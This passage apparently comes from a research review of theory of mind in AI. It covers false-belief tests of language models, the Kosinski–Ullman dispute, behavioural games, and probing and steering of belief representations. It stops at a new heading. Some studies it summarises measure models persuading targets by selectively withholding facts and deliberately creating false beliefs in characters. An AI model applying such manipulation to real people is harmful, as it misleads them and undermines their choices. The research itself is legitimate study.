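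The opponent's second reply, the fourth move of the puzzle, was harder to decode than Leela's own fifth move. Leela may represent replies less clearly than its own moves, but the choice of puzzles may also explain the difference. Leela had only one winning move at each turn, while Jenner and colleagues checked only that the opponent's first reply was fairly predictable. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that preferences Leela learned in training can override its look-ahead, so it may work out a good line of play and still choose a different move.

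Even if Leela uses the opponent's replies, it need not represent the opponent's goal. That goal is always to win, so the network can find a likely reply by looking for a good move for the other side. This resembles the method of Raileanu and colleagues, whose players ran their own policies from the other player's position, except that Leela never has to infer its opponent's goal. Testing for a representation of the goal would require a network trained against opponents with different aims, such as winning or playing for a draw.

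### Probing for another agent's goal

Such tests are rare. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe interpretability work on systems of several learning agents as "anecdotal". They propose applying probes, activation patching and steering to them, and note that steering has already shifted a single agent's preferences among its own goals.

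Driving suits this work because a driver has to anticipate where other vehicles are going. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for predictions about surrounding vehicles and for the car's own plan. Such predictions are closer to other agents' intentions than a partner's cooking speed is, but a policy could predict that another car will turn left without representing that car's destination.

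The clearest decoding of other agents' goals comes from a network trained, like ToMnet, to predict behaviour rather than to succeed at a task of its own. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), the network learned from records of agents pursuing sequences of subgoals in a small grid. The records did not state the subgoals, but linear probes could decode them from the network's deeper layers.

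## Testing language models with questions about other minds

Language models learn from text that often describes what people want and what they mistakenly believe. Researchers can therefore test these models much as psychologists test children, by telling a story and asking what a character believes or will do.

### A story, its control and an alteration

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used a story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, which tests whether its answer matches the actual contents. It completes another about what she tells a friend she has found before opening it, which tests whether its answer matches her false belief. Kosinski generated 1,000 completions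 of each sentence with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Sam saw popcorn in every completion of the first sentence and told her friend about chocolate in every completion of the second.

Psychologists call this an unexpected-contents test. The Sally–Anne test is an unexpected-transfer test, because someone moves the object.

A model could pass the test by repeating the label or by always answering as if the character is wrong. To detect these shortcuts, researchers change a detail so that Sam should be right.

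| Version | What happens | What Sam should believe is in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the label without looking inside | chocolate |
| True-belief control | Sam looks inside, then reads the label | popcorn |
| Small alteration | The bag is transparent | popcorn |

GPT-4 passed the control a little less decisively, with Sam telling her friend about popcorn in 88.5% of completions. A critic of Kosinski's work introduced the transparent bag.

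### The dispute between Kosinski and Ullman

Kosinski first made the case for theory of mind in language models in early 2023, in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. An early version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the paper's false-belief tasks. The next version solved 70%, about as many as six-year-old children, and GPT-3.5 solved 90%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

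In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) gave GPT-3.5 altered versions of two theory-of-mind stories. In one, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, the model assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when the story said Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had packed the popcorn and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark, who had moved the cat, thinking it was still in the basket.

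Some of the answers depended on details unrelated to minds. Ullman first reported that the transparent bag also misled GPT-3.5 when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, but later corrected this. An extra space in the original prompt had made chocolate a likelier answer than popcorn.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Passing the altered stories would not settle the question, because Ullman, like Block, thinks that we judge minds partly by the processes behind their behaviour. A test can therefore be valid for children and still prove little about a machine.

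Kosinski replied that a few hand-picked failures are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, and that GPT-3.5 might simply not understand transparency. Kosinski also made the test much stricter. Each of its 40 tasks had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed version of all four, for example with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The model had to answer two questions about each of the eight stories, and it failed the task if it got any answer wrong. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories for the test, so the models could not have memorised them.

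GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% with the controls added. It had evidently been getting many of the original stories right for the wrong reasons. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, with 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks solved.

However, the controls did not include transparent containers, and GPT-4 still had trouble with them. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) gave it 14 stories with such containers, 20 times each. The character in each story is delighted with what she finds, and GPT-4 had to say which of two foods she loves eating. It was right about 20% of the time, much worse than guessing. The researchers then spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time.

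| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Kosinski's suggestion about transparency doesn't fit these results, since saying that anyone could see inside made no difference. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at something will recognise it. They treat this as a gap in common sense, and the results do show that the model was doing more than matching the story to a familiar pattern. But working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind, and the sentence that helped most comes close to stating what the character knows.

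### People make mistakes too

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people. Both the people and the models scored almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories and on new stories written to rule out memorisation. The GPT models did poorly on alterations like Ullman's, but a separate group of 757 people also failed on half of the altered stories.

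If people also fail these stories, a model's failure cannot by itself show that it lacks theory of mind. This is a more serious problem for Ullman's argument than anything in Kosinski's reply. People and models might still fail for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether either group was following a familiar script or overlooking a physical fact, such as that glass is transparent.

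Their faux pas test shows how misleading a score can be. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's bedroom, which Jill has just bought, are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and in every story of this kind the right answer is "no". Llama 2 beat people on this test, while GPT-4 did notably worse than people. But in nearly all their errors, the GPT models answered that the story did not give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered perfectly. Further tests suggested that Llama 2 was biased towards answering that characters were ignorant, which happened to be correct every time.

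### Fresh stories and newer models

By 2025, Kosinski's critics were more concerned with how models had learned to pass the tests than with whether they passed. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that developers may have trained newer models on tasks of this kind. Changing the names and objects in a test would not rule that out, so they ask for tests with radically different patterns. They also suggest that a model trained on false-belief tasks would tend to attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, as in the story of the transparent bag.

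The strongest models have little room to improve on the familiar question patterns. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. Knowing where the object really is tends to bias adults' estimates slightly, an effect called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no such bias, and in every condition it assigned a probability of almost 100% to the container that matched the character's belief. GPT-4o assigned that container about 77% when the story revealed where the object had gone, but only 43% when it did not.

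Results for other models vary a lot. On the false-belief stories in *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96, GPT-5 89 and the small Llama 3.1 8B 55. Size does not reliably predict the score, since Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 86 and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 59. The gaps are wider when a model has to create a false belief through its actions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 did this in about 80% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%.

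*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes the test closest to the kind that Pang and colleagues want. Its program, StorySim, generates stories in which characters move between rooms at random, except for a few fixed events. For example, Bob and Alice meet, Bob sees Alice leave for another room, and she later moves again without his knowledge. The model must then work out where Bob thinks Alice is. Getachew and Saparov searched a large collection of web text for any run of five words from these stories and found none.

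GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on a standard Sally–Anne story of five events. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Twelve students who had never seen the task averaged 96% on StorySim questions. The models probably did better on the standard story partly because they had memorised the classic test, but the random stories may also be harder to follow.

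Getachew and Saparov wrote pairs of questions with the same answer to separate a model's ability to follow a story from its ability to reason about minds. One question asks where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The other asks where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her, without mentioning anyone's beliefs. They tested several models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 family, on stories of 100 events. Every model did far better on the question about events. GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4 differed by only nine percentage points on the question about beliefs.

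This is good evidence that the models' problem was not just losing track of who went where. But the question about events also specifies which moment in the story to look for, which the model has to work out for itself when asked about beliefs. This extra search may explain part of the gap.

Getachew and Saparov found no sign that the models' wrong answers favoured Alice's most recent location, which is her real one. Models that ignored Bob's perspective would be expected to give that location, as young children do with Sally's marble. The most common wrong location was the first place where the two characters had met, which suggests a shortcut. In many other errors, the models gave no location. GPT-4 often answered that it lacked the information, as it had with faux pas, and R1 often ran out of space while reconstructing the story.

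A language model could answer some of these questions correctly by using learned associations between words, without tracking anyone's beliefs. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examined this possibility in 41 open-weight models. According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a story implies that a character knows, but language statistics did not fully explain the same sensitivity in people. Text alone may therefore teach a model part of what people do on these tests.

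### Remembering what someone used to believe

Most questions about false-belief stories concern a single moment, but people change their minds during conversations. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether language models can track these changes. In one dialogue, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes that same-day bookings are fine. In the fourth turn, he learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The model has to say what Alex believed before, what he believes now and when he changed his mind, choosing from four answers each time.

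A language model wrote the dialogues by playing both parts, with each change of belief planned in advance. Language models then removed dialogues that did not show the planned change and questions that seemed unanswerable, which left 5,794 questions. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Average accuracy across six models was as follows:

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% |
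| What does the character believe now? | 63.9% |
| What does one character think the other believes? | 47.2% |
| What does one character wrongly assume about the other? | 44.7% |
| What did the character believe before the change? | 27.7% |

The models usually detected that a belief had changed but were poor at identifying the earlier belief. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 40.9% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1%, well below chance, so it was biased toward a wrong answer, most likely the character's new belief. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to how recent information interferes with recall of older information in people.

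The models' difficulty may come more from recalling earlier parts of the dialogue than from reasoning about other minds. A useful control would ask about an ordinary fact that changes during the dialogue, such as the restaurant's opening hours. If models were equally bad at recalling the old hours, the result would not be evidence of a specific problem with beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how many of the questions a careful reader could answer. The six models they tested were small or fairly old, and the best known was GPT-4o mini.

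### Testing for a theory

A model might do well on all these tests by learning many separate rules about what people do in stories. Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for something more demanding, a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. They require it to have three properties:

- It is coherent if it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions.
- It is abstract if it works the same way in situations that differ only on the surface.
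- It is consistent if its predictions of actions from mental states agree with its inferences from actions back to mental states.

The model's theory does not have to be correct, or resemble a human one.

In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He either likes both fruits or dislikes one of them. Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which container he would open for all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his tastes and the real contents, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

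These predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of a rational person, which takes account of Jason's beliefs, his tastes and the walk. Models that left out one or more of these did worse. GPT-4o therefore passed the test of coherence, but the test was easy because the box is the rational choice in 85% of cases. The walk is worthwhile only if Jason thinks the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes.

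Muchovej and colleagues tested abstraction by turning the same problem into a choice of films. In MovieWorld, a visitor to a festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Every question about Jason has an exact counterpart in MovieWorld, so a model with one abstract theory should give matching answers in both settings.

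| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

To test whether GPT-4o was consistent, the researchers used the reasoning behind inverse planning to calculate what it should infer about Jason's mind, given its own predictions of his actions. They compared this with what it did infer, and GPT-4o failed the test. A more lenient test measured only whether the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. The researchers expected a near-perfect score, but GPT-4o fell short in both settings. They conclude that the model can approximate human judgments without an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

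The two extreme correlations are hard to interpret because the questions about beliefs also stated what was really in the containers or what the films were. A model that assumed characters were right about the world would give matching answers in both settings without inferring anything from their actions, so the correlation of 0.78 may overstate GPT-4o's ability.

The figure of 0.18 may understate its ability. The questions about desires cover 18 combinations of Jason's beliefs and his action. Under the rational model's rules, only four of these determine what he likes. Nine are consistent with more than one preference, and in the other five he walks to the basket when the rules imply he never would. Even a good reasoner would often have to guess, and its guesses in one setting need not match those in the other.

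Predictions of actions avoid this problem because each has a definite answer, so 0.48 is the most informative number. Some of the mismatch could still be reasonable, because a long wait and a short walk are not equally unpleasant. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use people as a benchmark, so nobody knows how closely people's answers would match across the two settings, and the altered stories are a reason not to assume that people would do almost perfectly. The researchers tested only one model, a May 2024 version, and expect others to do similarly. But GPT-5's results on the containers are very different from GPT-4o's, so the tests are worth repeating.

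### Many questions about beliefs, fewer about goals

The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) lists seven kinds of mental state that tests could cover, including desires and intentions, and finds that researchers have studied beliefs the most. Most of the benchmarks it reviews build on the Sally–Anne and unexpected-contents tests. *ToMATO* (2025) also criticizes earlier benchmarks for focusing on beliefs, and adds questions about intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge.

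False-belief tests usually make the character's goal obvious. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, Sally clearly wants her marble, and the model only has to work out where she thinks it is. Success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer what someone wants.

More recent work has begun to correct the imbalance. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 55% of the questions are about intentions and desires, and only 20% are about beliefs. But they report results by type of question rather than by mental state, so the results do not show whether questions about goals are harder.

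Getachew and Saparov did compare the two, and every model they tested scored lowest on questions about goals. In one story, Frank goes from one room through the hallway to another, and Bob makes the same moves shortly after him while five other characters come and go. The model has to say whom Bob is trying to follow. The question is about a goal, but a reader could answer it by finding two characters whose movements match, without considering what either of them wants. If Frank left unseen and Bob searched the room where he had last seen Frank, their movements would no longer match, and the model would have to combine Bob's goal with his mistaken belief about where Frank is.

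## Testing language models by how they act towards others

Asking a model questions about a story doesn't test whether it can act on its answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to what they do. They found that language models can have either ability without the other, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the knowing-doing gap. We tend to assume that a person who has one ability also has the other.

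Their simplest experiment was a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would fall short of the best possible score by an average of 1 per round. Llama 2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves. Playing the best reply to each prediction would have left it only 0.05 short per round, but it fell short by 0.97. Llama 3 70B fell short by 0.24 per round even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played almost perfectly, falling short by 0.07, but predicted only 64% of the moves.

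This definition of functional theory of mind depends only on results. A simple program that learned which moves had worked fell short by just 0.08, although it had no model of the opponent's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about how well a model adapts, not how it does so. Testing whether a model represents what others think or want requires a task that such a program would fail.

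### Persuasion with and without knowledge of the target

To change someone's mind on purpose, a persuader has to predict how each thing they might say would affect what the other person believes and chooses. Moore and colleagues call this planning theory of mind. It is a stricter test than a question about Sally, which can be answered with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. That rule isn't enough to work out what to say to her. The persuader may also have to notice what they don't know about the other person and find out.

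In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. In one game, the target at first preferred proposal C. It would switch to A, the persuader's choice, if it learned that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if it also learned that B speeds up development and increases trust, it would choose B. The persuader therefore had to reveal some effects and withhold others.

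In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the option that best fitted its preferences and information. It answered questions about both but volunteered nothing. In some games the persuader could see the target's preferences and information, and in others the persuader had to ask. Two more experiments used human targets, who either role-played assigned preferences or acted on their own preferences. The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

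| Target | Persuader | Knowledge and preferences hidden | Knowledge and preferences shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |

A persuader who stated effects at random would convince the program at most 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the program knew and liked. It asked fewer questions than people did (an average of 4.7 per game against 6.1) and stated more effects (5.3 against 2.5). In one game, its first three messages praised A for faster progress and greater public trust. It didn't ask about the target's preferences until the fourth message, and it then learned that the target disliked both.

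Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associations between cues and successful arguments, while people can use a causal model of the target's mind. o3's failures in the hidden games, where it couldn't see the target's knowledge and preferences, support the claim that it failed to plan around what it didn't know. Its wins in the games where it could see them are harder to explain by association alone. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 could win those games with the rule that targets choose whatever best satisfies their preferences. But this rule is close to the assumption of rationality behind inverse planning, and applying it to a target with incomplete information requires combining a goal with a belief. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that o3's failures might come from weak planning or memory, or from being used to more helpful partners.

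Human targets were more helpful, often volunteering what they wanted to know, and o3 persuaded about half of the role-players while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have convinced the program just 2% of the time. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its earlier favourite, while people could go along with the persuader. Given what they had learned, the role-players almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so the difference was not due to people being easily fooled.

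So success at persuasion is poor evidence of theory of mind, for people as well as for o3. The comparisons with human targets are also less reliable than those with the program. Moore and colleagues excluded over 40% of the role-playing games and more than half of the games that used people's own views, mostly because the target's first choice did not match their preferences. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

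### Creating a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Ben Slater and colleagues, turns the Sally–Anne test round. Instead of saying what a character believes, the model has to make the character believe it. One goal is that Olivia is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in the reception, but Olivia believes that the laptop is in the break room. A solution takes three steps:

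1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

The researchers gave six models 600 tasks of this kind, set in places such as a hotel and a hospital. Some tasks had several goals, and some required one character to hold a belief about another's belief. Forty people did 15 tasks each by dragging characters and objects around a screen. The models also answered questions about who believed what in stories where the same goals had already been achieved. To pass either version, a model had to get every part right. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

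| | Answered the questions | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Two older, smaller Claude models almost never created the beliefs. For the two newer Claude models and Gemini, the gap between the columns is the one that Riemer and colleagues describe. GPT-5 has no such gap on average, but it passed some tasks in only one version. It created the beliefs in 74 tasks where it got a question wrong, and failed to create them in 62 tasks where it answered every question correctly. Its answers about a situation are therefore a poor guide to what it can do there.

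Slater and colleagues also report that the models' success varied more between settings than people's did, and suggest that models may depend more on associations between words. The variation is weak evidence of this for GPT-5, because its pass rates on false beliefs had a standard deviation of about four percentage points across the five settings. With 88 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce that much variation.

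The task requires careful planning but only simple reasoning about minds. The characters obey every instruction and believe exactly what they have seen. A program could create simple false beliefs by following the same three steps each time, showing the character the object in one place, sending the character out, and moving the object. The characters also have no desires, so GPT-5's success is not evidence that it can represent what someone else wants.

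### Working back from moves to reasoning

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried to infer players' reasoning from their choices. In their main game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. People and language models played 150 rounds as the employee. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how the employee would react to the program's choices.

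The researchers fitted several mathematical models of a player to these choices. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 0.60 probability that the employer won't inspect, but works anyway. The employer inspects, and the employee earns a reward. Three of the models then predict the next move as follows.

- *Reinforcement learning* considers only what paid off. Say the player valued working and shirking at 0.50 each, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The value of working rises to 0.50 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so the player will probably work again.
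- *Fictitious play* keeps track of the employer's moves. After an inspection, the probability of no inspection falls to 0.60 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.48. Inspection is now slightly more likely than not, so this player will probably work too.
- *Influence play* also considers how the player's own move affects the employer. Having seen the employee work, the employer will expect more work and have less reason to inspect. The model adds κ × (1 − Q) to the previous estimate, where Q is the probability that the employer had given to the employee working, and κ is the weight the player puts on this effect. If Q is 0.61 and κ is 0.2, the probability of no inspection is 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.56, so the player will probably shirk.

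Real players are inconsistent, so each model assigns a probability to each choice. With a moderate amount of randomness, the probability of shirking is 0.43 under reinforcement learning, 0.44 under fictitious play and 0.67 under influence play. One choice to shirk therefore favours influence play over either of the other models by about 1.5 to 1, and ten such choices would favour it by more than 60 to 1.

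This round hardly distinguishes reinforcement learning from fictitious play, but others can. Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors has just won with paper against an opponent who usually plays scissors. A player using reinforcement learning will repeat what won last time and choose paper, while one using fictitious play will expect the opponent's usual scissors and choose rock.

Sohail and colleagues estimated the learning rate, κ and the amount of randomness from the players' choices. Influence play becomes fictitious play when κ is zero, so it can always fit the same choices at least as well. To avoid favouring it for its flexibility, they compared the models by estimating how well each would predict choices it had not been fitted to. They tested some language models twice, the second time asking them to predict the employer's move before each choice. Payoffs in the table are on a scale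 from 0 to 1.

| Player | Average payoff | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | influence play |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.56 | influence play |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.50 | fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | none beat fixed odds |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 0.45 | influence play |

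The model that best fits a player's choices can still reproduce its behaviour poorly. DeepSeek without the extra prompt worked in 1.4% of rounds, but when Sohail and colleagues ran simulations with the reinforcement learning model fitted to it, the simulated players worked in 66%. DeepSeek was shirking almost every time and hardly learning from rewards. The influence play model did much better for people, reproducing how often they worked, how often they switched and what they earned. For GPT-5, it reproduced the work rate and the payoff but predicted switching in 43% of rounds, when GPT-5 switched in 53%.

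The comparison also leaves out a simpler explanation, which is that the player may just dislike repeating a move. Influence play differs from fictitious play in that working makes the player readier to shirk next time, and vice versa. A dislike of repetition would produce the same pattern without any thought for the employer, and none of the rival models included it. Influence play fitted Gemini best when Gemini predicted first, even though its predictions of the employer were worse than chance, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

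A second game, rock, paper, scissors, tested whether players adjust to opponents who reason at different depths. The simplest opponent did not reason about the player, and the most sophisticated reasoned two steps deep. GPT-5 earned more than people against every opponent, and its lead was largest against the most sophisticated. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, and DeepSeek did much worse. The comparison with people is not quite fair, since the language models could see a record of the last ten rounds while people had to remember them. But a player who only repeated winning moves would struggle against opponents who anticipated them, so this game gives better evidence than the inspection game that a player is reasoning about its opponent.

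### Using information and finding it out

o3 could not work out what a target knew and wanted, while GPT-5 beat people at creating false beliefs and at playing against sophisticated opponents. GPT-5 is a newer model, which may explain the difference. Moore and colleagues did not test it, and neither of the other studies tested o3. But the tasks also make different demands. Slater and colleagues tell the model which beliefs to create, and in rock, paper, scissors every round gives the player new evidence about the opponent. In the persuasion game, a player who doesn't ask doesn't find out.

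An experiment with a later model suggests that the demands of the task matter. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had GPT-5.4 play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. The seeker wins by choosing the same one of two actions as its opponent, and the hider wins by choosing the other. Without help, GPT-5.4 picked the best action in 67% of 54 decisions. When Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent expected it to do, this rose to 96%. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's expectations from past rounds, and its average squared error was about twice that of guessing 50% every time. (The opponents' expectations were usually close to 50%, so that guess is hard to beat.)

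This matches o3's jump from 6% to 65% when it could see the program's knowledge and preferences. Both models are much better at using information about another's mind than at obtaining it. Weaker models often fail even when they have the information. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) paired identical models, gave each a profession, and asked both to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one condition, only one player knew both professions. That player should choose the word associated with its partner's profession, because that is the only profession the partner knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated this way nearly every time, but most of the 14 models did so in only 20–30% of games. They often failed because the player who knew both professions forgot that its partner did not.

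The three main studies provide much less evidence about goals than about beliefs. In the games that Sohail and colleagues used, the opponent's payoffs never changed. Only the persuasion game required a player to find out what someone else wanted, and o3 failed when it played against the program.

### Why stricter tests still leave doubt

A well-designed test can rule out particular shortcuts, such as repeating what won or stating every available fact, but not shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Riemer and colleagues point out that a system could predict another agent perfectly by using something that always accompanies the agent's reasons, without representing those reasons. Similarly, Xie and colleagues note that a mathematical model fitted to a language model's choices may describe them without being the computation that produces them.

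Failure is ambiguous too, because a model may lack information about the other's goal, or may have it and not act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found signs of the second problem in a language model navigating a small grid with no other agents. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. Using probes, they could also read the model's situation from its activations more reliably than its actions reflected it. Yet editing the activations during its reasoning gave the researchers little control over its next action, while transplanting text from its reasoning about other decisions strongly redirected it.

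## What language models encode about characters and users

Researchers study what a language model encodes about a character or user by reading and altering the activations of models whose weights are public. Most of these models are smaller or older than the ones in the behavioural tests. Most of the work concerns beliefs, and less of it examines what characters want or what a chatbot encodes about its user.

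### Reading and shifting beliefs

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to read whether a statement about a story was true and whether a character in the story would believe it. In one story from the early studies, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave the model each version followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk".

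A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps separate activations for each. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhu and colleagues probed every head at the final token. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

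The researchers then asked Mistral what Noor believed, offered it two answers, and shifted the activations of the most informative heads while it replied. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

| Direction of the shift | Noor saw the swap | Noor missed the swap | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "Noor believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
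| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "Noor believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without a shift, Mistral usually answered with what was really in the pitcher. Shifting along the direction the probe had found for Noor's belief did not help, but shifting along the direction for Noor holding a false belief doubled Mistral's accuracy when Noor missed the swap.

After the shift, Mistral got both versions of a story right 58% of the time. It couldn't have done this by always contradicting the facts, because it would then have given the same answer to both versions and got one wrong. So it must have had information about what Noor saw, but its bias towards reality had kept that information out of its answers. The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, are less convincing. The same kind of shift raised its accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character missed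 the change, but lowered it from 73% to 63% when the character saw it. It got both versions right 38% of the time, compared with 37% before.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues probed 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families, the largest about a thousand times the size of the smallest. Even in the smallest model, a probe could tell with 95% accuracy whether a statement was true. Accuracy was lower for characters' beliefs, reaching about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about 60% for a Pythia model of similar size, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model to follow instructions raised accuracy on beliefs by up to 29 percentage points.

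Large models have thousands of activations per token, so a probe might fit chance patterns. Bortoletto and colleagues checked for this by training probes on shuffled labels, which did no better than chance. But the probes for characters' beliefs became less accurate when the researchers added a few random tokens or an irrelevant statement to the prompt. Accuracy also fell when the prompt specified that the statement was about the end of the story, which should have made the question clearer. The accuracy of the probes for true statements hardly changed. Models' answers about beliefs are similarly sensitive to small changes in a story, and these results suggest that this sensitivity arises in the models' activations before they produce an answer.

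Bortoletto and colleagues also had more success with steering, or shifting a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took the average difference between a model's activations on good and bad completions of the same prompts, and added it to the activations as the model replied, without using a probe. Before steering, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 answered both versions of a story correctly 47% of the time. Their method raised this to 91%, compared with 59% for the method Zhu and colleagues had used.

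It is unclear what the added vector represents. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret it as a direction for taking another agent's perspective, but a contrast between good and bad completions might partly capture correctness in general. The vector also raised accuracy from 84% to 97% on stories where the character had seen the change. In those stories the character's belief matches the facts, so the model can answer correctly without taking anyone's perspective.

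Belief probes also work on models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in one such model encode what a character in a simple grid world believes.

### How a model looks up what a character knows

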